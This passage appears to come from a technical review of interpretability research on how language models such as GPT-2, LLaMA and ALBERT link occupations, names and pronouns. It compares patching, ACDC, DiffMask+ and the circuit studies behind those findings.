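The direct and indirect effects of the heads also add up to roughly the total effect, which isn't guaranteed in a network with many non-linear steps. This happens when patching a head changes the ratio by about the same amount whether the prompt contains "she" or "he", and Vig and colleagues confirmed that it does. In every model except the distilled one, the heads together mediated more than half of the total effect.

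The direct effect measures how the model's output changes when "she" becomes "he" but every head keeps its original attention weights. It therefore includes any link between the pronoun and "caring" that doesn't depend on the occupations. Patching attention makes the resolution measure somewhat less ambiguous, because a change in how attention is distributed at least involves the other words in the prompt.

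Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other decoder-only models, also had a few heads with large effects. In BERT and similar encoders, whether the effect was concentrated in a few heads depended on how the researchers scored continuations of several words, which these models have no single obvious way to do. In one large version of BERT, the effect was concentrated under one scoring method and spread out under another.

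### What the three strongest heads attend to

Vig and colleagues examined what the three heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small attend to. In the nurse and farmer prompt, head 5-10 (layer 5, head 10) attends from "she" to "nurse" and from "he" to "farmer", the stereotypical candidate in each case. Head 5-8 attends to the words just after that candidate, and head 4-6 attends to the other candidate. The ten WinoBias prompts with the largest total effects show roughly the same pattern. Larger versions of GPT-2 contain heads that behave similarly, such as head 10-12 in the medium model, which attends to the stereotypical candidate.

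The positions after "nurse" can already contain information about the nurse that earlier heads have moved there. Head 5-8, which attends to those positions, could therefore be using information about the same person as head 5-10, but less directly. The attention weights alone can't show whether it does.

Vig (2019) had already identified one of the three heads, 5-10, in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. The paper introduced a tool that draws attention weights as lines between words, and Vig used it to find that this head in GPT-2 small appeared to perform coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same thing. A year later, Vig and colleagues found that the same head had one of the largest measured effects on biased continuations. They also mention a head in BERT, also in layer 5, whose attention was highly predictive of coreference.

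In the 2019 example, the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" was followed by either "She" or "He". The head attended strongly from "She" to "nurse", and from "He" it attended more to "doctor", so the label "coreference head" was based on another gender stereotype. Vig described the head as resolving coreference "based on the perceived gender of certain words", which is a narrower claim than that it resolves pronouns in general. The two observations agree, but they come from the same kind of sentence, so they aren't independent evidence about two different abilities. They don't establish that GPT-2 has a general mechanism for resolving pronouns that its gender bias uses.

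The patching experiment shows, as the visualisation could not, that changing only where these heads attend shifts the continuation in the same direction as swapping the pronoun would. In sentences with two people and a gendered pronoun, some of GPT-2's bias therefore works through heads that link the pronoun to one of the people. A separate component that added an association between women and caring at the pronoun would not produce this result.

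The experiment could not have found heads that resolve pronouns without using gender. Suppose a head always attends from the pronoun to the subject of the sentence, whether the pronoun is "she" or "he". The head might be essential for understanding the sentence, but its attention weights would be the same in both runs, so swapping them would change nothing and its indirect effect would be zero. Because the method detects only heads whose attention depends on the pronoun's gender, every head it finds will look connected to gender.

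Vig and colleagues didn't test whether head 5-10 also handles ordinary reference. Such a test would need sentences in which gender gives no clue, such as ones about two women, or about a trophy and a suitcase. Researchers could then check whether the head still attends to the right referent and whether patching it changes the answer. Vig and colleagues also didn't try sentences such as "The woman examined the man because she", which would show whether the head responds to factual gender in the same way as to stereotypes. Mueller and colleagues still cite their work as an example of heads that specialise in coreference.

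These heads may also have functions unrelated to gender. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by breaking the output of each attention layer into many simpler features. It identified head 5-5, one of Vig and colleagues' ten strongest, as an induction head, which helps the model continue a sequence of words that appeared earlier in the text. It described head 7-5, also among the ten, as having many functions, and some of its features track family relationships. The list of notable heads gives no role for 5-10, 5-8 or 4-6, but the inspection covered only ten features per head and could easily have missed one. Switching off head 5-5 to reduce bias would probably damage the model's ability to continue repeated text, though backup heads could hide part of both the damage and the reduction in bias.

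The neuron and attention results can't be combined into one account of how "nurse" leads to "she", because they come from different tasks. The neuron effects were strongest in early layers, at the occupation word, when the model had to predict a pronoun. The attention effects were strongest in middle layers, in attention from the pronoun, when the model had to resolve it. Vig and colleagues did not patch heads on "The nurse said that", where some head has to carry gender to the last word before the model can predict a pronoun. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) later searched GPT-2 small for those heads and found them mostly in the last four layers, according to *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

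## The circuit for predicting he or she after an occupation, a noun or a name

Scoring heads one at a time doesn't reliably find the ones that carry gender to the last word of "The nurse said that". Heads that duplicate each other can all score low, and the ten highest-scoring heads may not be the ten with the largest combined effect. Testing every combination is impractical, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 770 trillion sets of ten. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues therefore compared individual scoring with two methods that search for a whole set of components, ACDC and DiffMask+, in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*.

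### ACDC: removing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced automated circuit discovery (ACDC) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers had previously searched for circuits by hand. To use ACDC, the researcher supplies a graph of the model's components, a threshold τ, prompts that produce the behaviour, and corrupted versions that don't. For "The nurse said that", the corrupted version could be "The man said that".

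ACDC starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. It takes one edge into the output, for example the edge from the last MLP layer, and replaces the value that passes along it with the value from the corrupted prompt. If the prediction barely changes, ACDC removes the edge, leaving its corrupted value in place for all later tests. Otherwise the edge stays. After testing every edge into the output, ACDC moves back one component at a time, testing the edges into each, until it reaches the embeddings.

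To decide whether the prediction has barely changed, ACDC compares the full model *G* with the current circuit *H* and with the same circuit minus the edge, *H*<sub>new</sub>. It removes the edge if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It is computed over the whole vocabulary, so an edge can stay in the circuit because it affects words other than "he" and "she". Researchers interested only in the pronoun can use a narrower measure, such as the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities.

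Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against circuits that researchers had found by hand. In one task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit found by hand.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. Because ACDC compares each removal only with the circuit just before it, many small losses can add up to a large one. In another task, where a small language model completes the documentation of a Python function, a threshold of 0.095 left 34 of 1,377 edges, but the divergence from the full model reached 1.2 and the circuit on average favoured the wrong completion. A threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges, and the circuit favoured the right completion.

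ACDC can also miss redundant components. If either of two heads is enough to produce "she", removing the first doesn't change the output, so ACDC discards it and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with two such heads, where ACDC recovered only one. A head's absence from an ACDC circuit is therefore weak evidence that the head doesn't carry gender.

### DiffMask+: learning which heads to replace

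DiffMask+ considers all the heads at once. Chintam and colleagues adapted it from an earlier method, DiffMask, which learns a separate selection of components for each input. DiffMask+ learns one selection for the whole dataset. It gives each head *i* a number *m<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, and together these numbers form a mask. The model then runs on the original prompt with each head's output *h<sub>i</sub>* replaced by a mixture:

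$$h'_i = (1 - m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,\tilde h_i$$

where *h̃<sub>i</sub>* is the head's output on the altered prompt, such as "The man said that". A value of 0 leaves the head alone, and a value of 1 patches it completely.

A mask of only zeros and ones would be easy to interpret but impossible to train by gradient descent, which needs quantities that can change gradually. DiffMask+ therefore draws each *m<sub>i</sub>* from a distribution that can produce intermediate values but often produces exactly 0 or 1. Training adjusts the distributions, all of which start in the middle, to minimise the sum of three terms:

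$$\frac{\tilde p(\text{stereotypical})}{\tilde p(\text{anti-stereotypical})} \;+\; \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{heads patched}] - \alpha\big) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)$$

Here *p* is the model's prediction without the mask and *p̃* is its prediction with the mask. The first term is small when patching makes the anti-stereotypical pronoun much more likely than the stereotypical one. The second term penalises masks that patch more than α heads, and training raises its weight λ when the mask exceeds α. The third term penalises changes to the prediction as a whole. Chintam and colleagues set α to 10 and β to 1, trained for 200 passes through the data and kept the ten heads with the highest expected mask values.

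The third term affects which heads DiffMask+ selects. If one head carries only the nurse's gender and another also carries the fact that the subject is a person, patching either could change the pronoun. But patching the second may also disturb other predictions, so DiffMask+ tends to select the first. ACDC and simple scoring do not have this tendency when they measure only the two pronouns.

### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

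Chintam and colleagues ran both methods on GPT-2 small, along with the causal mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had used. They used a larger version of the Professions dataset, which combined 299 occupation words with 17 sentence openings to make 5,083 sentences. The altered sentences again had "man" or "woman" in place of the occupation. They patched only at the last position, where the model predicts the pronoun.

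For causal mediation analysis, they patched each head's output separately and took the ten heads with the largest indirect effects. For ACDC, they measured the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities and removed an edge if doing so changed that difference by less than 0.01. This threshold is about a twentieth of the 0.19 difference that Vig and colleagues found after "The nurse said that". ACDC also kept some MLP layers and embeddings, but the comparison covers only attention heads.

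All three methods ranked the same five heads in their top ten, and most of the selected heads were in the last four of the model's twelve layers. The overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, since three random sets of ten would share 0.05 heads on average, or about 0.4 if each set came entirely from the last four layers. The heads selected by causal mediation analysis and ACDC overlapped more with each other than with those selected by DiffMask+, which included four that the other two methods did not select. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the penalty on changing other predictions explains these four.

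The agreement suggests that the identification of these five heads doesn't depend on one search method. However, all three methods used the same sentences and replacements, so they share any weakness in those. As in the neuron experiment by Vig and colleagues, the choice of "man" and "woman" means the results can't separate stereotypes from factual gender.

### Why the middle-layer heads did not reappear

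Vig and colleagues found their strongest heads in layers 4 and 5. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets explain the difference, since the earlier experiment on heads used pronoun-resolution sentences. But the experiments also differed in what they patched, since Vig and colleagues replaced only a head's attention weights and Chintam and colleagues replaced its whole output.

Patching attention weights can't detect a head that always attends to the subject, but patching the head's output can, because this can replace female information with male. Output patching misses head 5-10, which attention patching detected in the earlier experiment, because the head's attention depends on the pronoun and "The nurse said that" doesn't contain one. The two experiments would probably select different heads even if the model had a single mechanism for gender.

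The two lists of heads are therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 uses different circuits for predicting and resolving pronouns. A fairer comparison would use the same model for both tasks and patch the outputs of its heads at the last position. Comparing heads alone would still miss any shared source that different heads draw on. For example, MLP layers at "nurse" might add a female association that heads in layer 5 use to connect "she" with the nurse and heads in layer 10 use to predict "she".

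### From a name to a pronoun

Work on names shows the earlier steps, because Mathwin and colleagues (2023) ran ACDC on GPT-2 small with separate nodes for different words in the sentence. Their prompts stop just before the pronoun at the end of a question, as in "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". The corrupted prompts begin "That person is a really great friend", which doesn't indicate gender. Conmy and colleagues describe the circuit that ACDC produced from 100 such examples with a threshold of 0.05.

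The circuit has three stages:

1. At the name, head 0-4 (layer 0, head 4) and the first MLP layer process the name's embedding. Further MLP layers at the same position, mainly those in layers 3 and 5, build on their output.
2. At "is", heads 4-3 and 6-0 attend back to the name and bring information about it forward. The MLP layer in layer 7 then processes this information and has more incoming connections than any other node in the circuit.
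3. At the last position, heads 9-7 and 10-9 attend to "is" and pass on the gender. The MLP layers in layers 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the output.

Mathwin and colleagues checked that these heads attend to the expected words when the model runs normally, and used path patching to confirm that the route through "is" matters. Information about the gender of "Dave" therefore reaches the end of the sentence partly through a word that has no gender. A search only for heads that attend from the last word to the name would miss this route.

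One circuit that Mathwin and colleagues found in this way achieved 65% of the full model's performance while using 5% of its head-position pairs. The 5% figure makes the circuit look more selective than it is, because many words in these prompts have little to do with the pronoun. Another circuit performed better than the full model, which can happen when the removed components make the right answer less likely. A good score alone therefore doesn't show that a circuit does what the full model does.

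The choice of corrupted prompts also affects which components the circuit contains. "That person" doesn't specify a gender, unlike "Dave", but it also isn't a name. Some of the components may therefore detect or locate a name rather than supply its gender. Replacing "Dave" with "Sarah" would keep those parts of the task the same and isolate gender better.

Heads 9-7 and 10-9 are in the last four layers, like most of the heads that Chintam and colleagues found for occupations. This is consistent with a shared final stage but doesn't establish one. It also suggests that in "The nurse said that", late heads could collect the gender at "said", which directly follows the occupation as "is" follows the name. Chintam and colleagues patched only at the last position, so their experiment doesn't show whether the heads draw on "nurse", "said" or both.

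### Do pronouns and occupational bias use the same features?

Two tasks can use the same heads for different information, so *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) compared the information itself. The paper studied GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open decoder-only model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer.

Their method starts from the difference between two logits and works backwards through the model's matrices. Let *n* be a vector with 1 at "she", −1 at "he" and 0 at every other token, and let *W<sub>U</sub>* be the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. For a single attention head, the method computes

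$$v = W_{OV}\, W_U\, n$$

The result is a feature vector, a direction in the space of the head's inputs. The further an input points in this direction, the more the head raises "she" relative to "he" when it attends to that input. For a path through two heads, Dunefsky and Cohan multiply by both heads' matrices. MLP layers aren't linear, so they approximate each layer using its gradient. They compare the feature vectors of two tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

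Dunefsky and Cohan first compared the pair "she" and "he" with the pair "her" and "him", after prompts containing gendered names. The table shows the three heads that mattered most for both pairs. Each effect is the change in the difference between the pair's two logits when they patched that head.

| Head | Effect on she/he | Effect on her/him | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-14 | 5.00 | 2.95 | 0.988 |
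| 13-11 | 3.05 | 1.89 | 0.935 |
| 15-13 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 0.982 |

A fourth head, 18-11, had a similarity of 0.983 but didn't affect either pair much. Its feature vectors were among the longest, so it could affect the pronoun strongly if it received the right information. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that where the head attends may explain why its effect wasn't larger.

These similarities are between two forms of the same pronouns and don't involve stereotypes. To study occupational bias, Dunefsky and Cohan used prompts such as "My friend [NAME] is an excellent" and subtracted the summed logits of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor" from those of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary". The relevant paths began at the name and passed through head 6-6 and then head 9-1. At the start of this route, the feature vector for occupations had a cosine similarity of 0.966 with the one for "she" and "he",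 or 0.977 when the path also included an early MLP layer.

On 600 artificial prompts, the size of the occupation feature at the name accounted for 88% of the variation in the model's preference between the two groups of occupations. In about a million tokens of ordinary text, the feature was strongest at female names such as "Rita" and "Catherine" and weakest at words that are male by definition, such as "husband", "brother" and "son". The direction that GPT-Neo uses to favour "nurse" over "programmer" therefore responds to factual gender as well as to names.

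Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model uses the same features for pronouns and occupations, and that simple attempts to remove the bias will probably damage pronoun prediction too. The evidence is fairly strong for the first part of the route from a name. But they chose the paths for occupational bias using a single pair of prompts. Part of the similarity may also come from the method, because both feature vectors are passed backwards through the matrices of heads 9-1 and 6-6. If these heads mostly pass on one kind of information, the vectors will be similar even if later layers use that information differently. Computing the vector for an unrelated pair of words along the same path would show how much of the similarity comes from these heads.

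Here GPT-Neo predicts an occupation from a name, so the stereotype must enter after the name's gender is available. With "The nurse said that", the model has to go the other way, from an occupation to a gender. The two tasks could share a representation of gender without sharing the components that connect it to occupations. The method also takes each head's attention weights as given, so it can't show whether the tasks use the same components to determine where the heads attend.

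### MLP layers and attention in LLaMA and Mistral

In *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, Prakash and Lee (2024) studied the step from occupation to gender in three larger open models (LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B). They patched the outputs of MLP layers at the occupation word. They took the replacement activations from "wrestler" and "nanny", two occupations with opposite stereotypes, instead of "man" and "woman". Neither occupation has a gender by definition, so the result is easier to connect with stereotypes.

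Patching layers 1 to 5 alone reversed which of "he" and "she" had the higher logit in 75% of sentences for LLaMA-3 and 73% for Mistral. The order reversed less often in LLaMA-2. Some failures occurred because Prakash and Lee had patched only the last token of occupations that the model splits into several, such as "entrepreneur". When they patched all the tokens of "entrepreneur" from an occupation with the same number of tokens, such as "librarian", the order reversed.

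Prakash and Lee also checked whether patching made the models treat the person as a wrestler or a nanny. They had each model continue 20 of the successfully reversed prompts for 30 tokens. Most continuations used the opposite pronoun but still mentioned the original occupation. In one, LLaMA-3 continued a sentence about a childcare worker with "he was supposed to be on duty". This suggests that the patch changes gender more than occupation. But the occupation word remains in the prompt with its embedding intact, so a model could repeat the word even if the patch had altered much of what the model associates with it.

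Prakash and Lee next looked for the heads that copy the gender association to the last position. They used attribution patching because these models have many more heads than GPT-2 small. This method estimates the effect of each patch from gradients instead of running the model separately for every head. They patched the 10 to 100 highest-scoring heads at the positions after the occupation, but none of these patches reversed the pronouns. Apart from the top head, the heads within a layer had similar scores, which suggests that many heads contribute to the copying.

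They therefore patched the attention output of every layer that contained one of the top 90 heads, up to layer 20. On average, this covered 15 layers in LLaMA-3 and 18 in the other two models. The order reversed in 80% of sentences for LLaMA-3 and about 70% for LLaMA-2, but in fewer than half for Mistral. Extending the limit to layer 25 raised the figure to 85% for LLaMA-2 and 83% for Mistral.

Prakash and Lee interpret these reversals as evidence for heads that copy bias. The architecture guarantees part of the result, since replacing all attention outputs after the occupation must reproduce the prediction from the other sentence. The number of layers the reversal required is the informative finding. Ten heads may account for much of the movement in GPT-2 small, but no similarly small group did in these three models.

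Finally, Prakash and Lee patched the MLP layers from layer 21 upwards at the last position. The order stayed the same in 93% of sentences for LLaMA-3, 97% for Mistral and all sentences for LLaMA-2. The few reversals mostly involved male occupations followed by "cried because" or female ones followed by "yelled because", and they suspect that these layers associate the verbs with a gender. When they converted intermediate vectors directly into logits, more than 70% of sentences already showed the stereotypical order by layer 20 in LLaMA-3 and by layer 22 in the other two models.

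Prakash and Lee had also proposed that the late MLP layers widen the gap between the pronouns. Counting reversals can't test this, because a layer can change the size of the gap without changing which pronoun is more likely. The result is therefore compatible with the circuit for names in GPT-2 small, where late MLP layers had the largest direct effect on the output.

### The route from "nurse" to "she"

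The experiments suggest the following route, although they come from different models and no single experiment has tested all of it.

At "nurse", early MLP layers add a female association to the word's vector. Patching supports this directly in LLaMA-3 and Mistral, and less clearly in LLaMA-2. It is plausible but less certain in GPT-2 small. Vig and colleagues found the strongest neuron effects at the occupation word, in the embeddings and first layer, but they replaced that word with "man" and didn't separate MLP layers from attention.

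Attention heads then carry the association to "that", but which heads do this is an open question. In GPT-2 small, three search methods agree on five heads, and most of the heads the methods selected are in the last four layers. In LLaMA and Mistral, many heads across many layers appear to be involved. The association may pass through "said" on the way to "that", but this is a conjecture based on the circuit for names.

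At "that", the model converts the association into a higher logit for "she". Late heads could do this directly, or MLP layers could do it using information from the heads. Patching shows that late heads in GPT-2 small influence the pronoun, but it is uncertain how much of the conversion after an occupation happens in these heads and how much in the MLP layers. In the three larger models, layers after the twentieth rarely change which pronoun has the higher logit.

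It is also partly conjecture that "woman" is processed by the same circuit as "nurse". "Woman" needs no stereotype to connect it with "she", so the two words could differ at the first step and share everything after it. The evidence from GPT-Neo favours a shared representation of gender, but it is based on names. A direct test would be to run the same search twice on one model, once with pairs such as "nurse" and "mechanic" and once with "woman" and "man", and compare the resulting circuits.

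## The circuits for resolving pronouns and tracking people when gender gives no clue

In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available", Paul and George are both men, so a model must use something other than gender to link "he" to George. The components that make this link are the natural ones to compare with the bias components.

Researchers have mapped one circuit for keeping two people apart in great detail, but it handles names and not pronouns.

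### Choosing between two names in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They built their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. The model gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's in 99.3% of the sentences. The average gap was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the recipient.

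To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, working backwards from the output. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads and grouped them into seven classes.

| Heads | Position | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads (0-1, 0-10, 3-0) | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat |
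| Previous-token heads (2-2, 4-11) | word after the first "John" | first "John" | copy information about "John" one place to the right |
| Induction heads (5-5, 5-8, 5-9, 6-9) | second "John" | word after the first "John" | also signal the repeat |
| S-inhibition heads (7-3, 7-9, 8-6, 8-10) | last word | second "John" | turn later heads away from "John" |
| Name movers (9-6, 9-9, 10-0) | last word | "Mary" | raise the score of the name they attend to |
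| Negative name movers (10-7, 11-10) | last word | "Mary" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers (eight heads in layers 9 to 11) | last word | varies | take over if the name movers fail |

The circuit therefore detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the one that remains. Wang and colleagues tested the copying directly. They multiplied the vectors at many names by the matrix that determines what a name mover head passes on, then converted the results into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

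The suppression step works in a less obvious way. The S-inhibition heads pass on the identity of the repeated name and also the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both were reversed. A simple sum predicts the resulting logit gap well:

$$\text{gap} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

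Each *s* is 1 if the signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and *s*<sub>name</sub> is 0 if the patched signal concerns an unrelated name. Position has more than twice as much weight as the name, and reversing the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer "John". So GPT-2 distinguishes John from Mary mostly by their positions in the sentence, and a position signal would work equally well for two women or two men.

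When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the logit gap fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This test measures faithfulness, which can't show on its own that a circuit is complete. A circuit of only 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's gap. But when all three name movers in the full model were switched off, the gap fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

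A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether performance falls equally in both. It did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that would expose a difference, the circuit's gap and the model's gap differed by up to 3.09, so the model must have other ways of doing the task. The analysis also left the MLP layers in place, and switching off all but the first made the model fail.

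Two of the induction heads, 5-5 and 5-8, were also among the ten that Vig and colleagues found for biased pronoun resolution. Head 5-8 seems to behave similarly in both tasks. It attends rather weakly to the word after the earlier mention of a name, much as it attended to the words after the stereotypical candidate in Vig and colleagues' study. It may help locate a person in both tasks.

The task tests name selection rather than pronoun resolution, since the prompt contains no pronoun and the model only has to identify the name that occurs once. Wang and colleagues exploited this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk away, so that both names were repeated. The model then rated "John" more likely than "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The added sentence about Mary would not confuse a reader about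 who received the milk, so the circuit seems to track repetition more than who did what.

Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, largely for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and results can be compared with existing work on the circuit. The task is also useful for studying gender bias because much of the work on bias heads used the same model, and because both tasks require late heads to bring information about a person to the last word.

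### Pronouns in BERT and ALBERT

Early evidence for attention heads that link pronouns to earlier mentions came from BERT. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) treated each of the model's 144 heads as a classifier whose answer was the word it attended to most. The paper tested the heads on texts in which annotators had marked which phrases refer to the same thing. Head 5-4 picked a correct earlier mention for 64% of pronouns, compared with 29% for always choosing the nearest mention and 70% for a small set of hand-written rules.

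Those texts contain plenty of gender clues, and the comparison rules match mentions partly by gender, so the 64% doesn't show how well the head would do on "Paul tried to call George". Clark and colleagues also observed attention without changing it. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cautions that attention visualisations are often cherry-picked and should not count as definitive evidence. The accuracy figure avoids cherry-picking because it covers a whole dataset, but it doesn't show that BERT's predictions depend on the head.

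Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, came closer to a test without gender, and they did intervene on the model. They used 200 pairs of Winograd sentences, such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't" followed by either "successful" or "available". They replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared the probabilities of "Paul" and "George" in that position. Most of the analysis concerns the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same 64 heads in every layer. ALBERT got both sentences right in 31.5% of the pairs, compared with 94.1% for people, and the main experiments used 58 pairs that it had solved.

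The researchers ran the model on both sentences of a pair, swapped the vector at one word and layer, and measured how far the preference between the names shifted. In the early layers, swaps had a large effect at "successful" or "available". In the middle layers an effect appeared at other words, sometimes at the comma, and from layer 9 at the two names. Swapping the outputs of single heads showed a similar route:

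1. Heads 8 and 11 move information from the last word to neutral places elsewhere in the sentence.
2. Heads 45 and 53 bring it to the two names.
3. Head 60, in the last layer, attends from the blank to one of the names.

In total, 23 heads had at least one significant effect. Information took a different route when grammatical number gave the answer. In "They tried to call George but", followed by a blank and then "weren't" or "wasn't", it went almost straight from the verb to the blank. Some heads contributed in both cases, and others in only one. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) adds evidence that number has its own components. Ablating a circuit found for number made a language model worse at telling "himself" or "herself" from "themselves".

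If different clues take partly different routes through the model, pronoun resolution may have no single circuit for gender bias to share. Gender could have its own route that joins the others only where the model selects a person. However, Yamakoshi and colleagues call their results exploratory, and two features of the experiment limit how well they generalize. The blank replaced the pronoun, so the model was filling in a name instead of interpreting "he". ALBERT, like BERT, can also use later words, whereas a decoder-only model has to combine "he" and "available" at a position after "he".

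### Binding people to what the text says about them

After selecting a person, a model often also needs to retrieve what the text has said about them. For example, if a text has used "her" for the accountant, the model needs to retrieve that pronoun when it reaches "the accountant" again. Entity binding, the model's internal link between a person and such attributes, makes this possible. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied entity binding with simpler attributes in nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on the full set of ten.

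In one of their examples, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and has to say what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs the names and foods differently: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea". This time the question is about Ann. The researchers copy the vector at the last word of the second prompt into the run on the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The answer then reveals what the vector contained:

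- "Jam" means that the vector held a position. Ann comes second in the second prompt, and the second person in the first prompt loves jam. This is the positional mechanism.
- "Ale" means that it held the name "Ann", which the model used to look up Ann's drink in the first prompt. This is the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it held a pointer to the answer itself. This is the reflexive mechanism.

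Earlier studies had found that position explained the answers well when there were only two or three people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the list to 20 and found that position controlled the answer at either end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The position signal there spreads over neighbouring places, so if the copied vector points to the tenth person, the model may answer with what the ninth or the twelfth person loves. The model then needs the name or the pointer to identify the exact person.

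The researchers summarised this in a formula for the score of the answer in group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The three indices are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The first term is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the place in the list. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals affect exactly one place each, with weights that also vary by place. On a scale where 1 means the formula's predictions are identical to the model's, the formula scored about 0.95 for one Gemma model. A version that used only the positional signal, as an exact pointer, scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from spreading the probability evenly over all the answers.

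Word order determines whether the name or the pointer matters more. Attention only reaches earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the vector at "Tim" can't include information about tea. The model can therefore use "Tim" to look up "tea" directly, but answering "Who loves tea?" takes an extra step that produces a pointer to Tim. The ablations are consistent with this. When the answer came last in its group, removing the lexical term lowered the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the reflexive term barely mattered. When the answer came first, the pattern was reversed.

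To check that the pointer didn't contain the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which the first prompt didn't mention. Copying the vector no longer made the model answer with Ann's food, but copying it one layer later, after retrieval, did produce "cod". The earlier vector must therefore have indicated where to find an answer without containing it.

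None of these tasks involves pronouns or stereotypes, but they suggest how a model might retrieve a stated pronoun. "Her" normally follows the occupation it belongs to, so when "the accountant" is mentioned again, the model should rely heavily on the lexical mechanism to retrieve the pronoun. The key would be the occupation word, which also brings in the stereotype. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that the stated pronoun and the stereotypical one reach the answer by the same copying route, which competes with another route that repeats the most recent pronoun.

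A model can also use different heads to find the right place in the text and to read what is there. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models texts in which two boxes swap their contents, followed by a question about one of them. In Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads answered with 89% accuracy. One group of these heads acted as a pointer, determining where the model reads its answer, and a later group retrieved the object. When Oh and Demberg replaced only the pointer group's attention weights with those from a prompt that listed the boxes in a different order, the logit of the object at the newly indicated place rose by 6.79.

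### Predicting "her" or "them"

*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) studies prompts whose next word is a pronoun. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model can continue with "them". If "bike" replaces "sister", "her" is more natural, since people don't normally wave at bikes. The main results are for Qwen3-1.7B, and the paper reports comparable results for a smaller Qwen3 model and GPT-2 medium.

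They first measured what affects the choice between the plural and the singular pronoun. Linking the two people with "with" instead of "and" made the plural much less likely, as did replacing a person with an object, such as a bike. Whether the two people had the same gender made little difference. To find the circuit, they patched activations from prompts with "bike" or "with" into prompts where the model had preferred "them", and measured how far the probability of "them" fell. They used activation patching and path patching, and inspected the attention of the heads that mattered most.

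Head 13-6, which Dang and colleagues call a pronoun interpretation head, links mentions of the same person. It attends from "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary", and when the researchers added "them" to the prompt, it attended from "them" to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". Head 17-9 attends from the last word to the whole phrase if the two nouns make a plausible pair. It does not attend to "bike", and it attends little to a second person after "with". Heads 23-12 and 23-13 also attend from the last word, and are in the only layer whose attention affected the output directly. They attend to both "Mary" and "sister" before "them", and 23-12 attends to "Mary" alone when the second noun is "bike". The more they attended to the second noun relative to the first, the more the model favoured the plural (a correlation of nearly 0.8).

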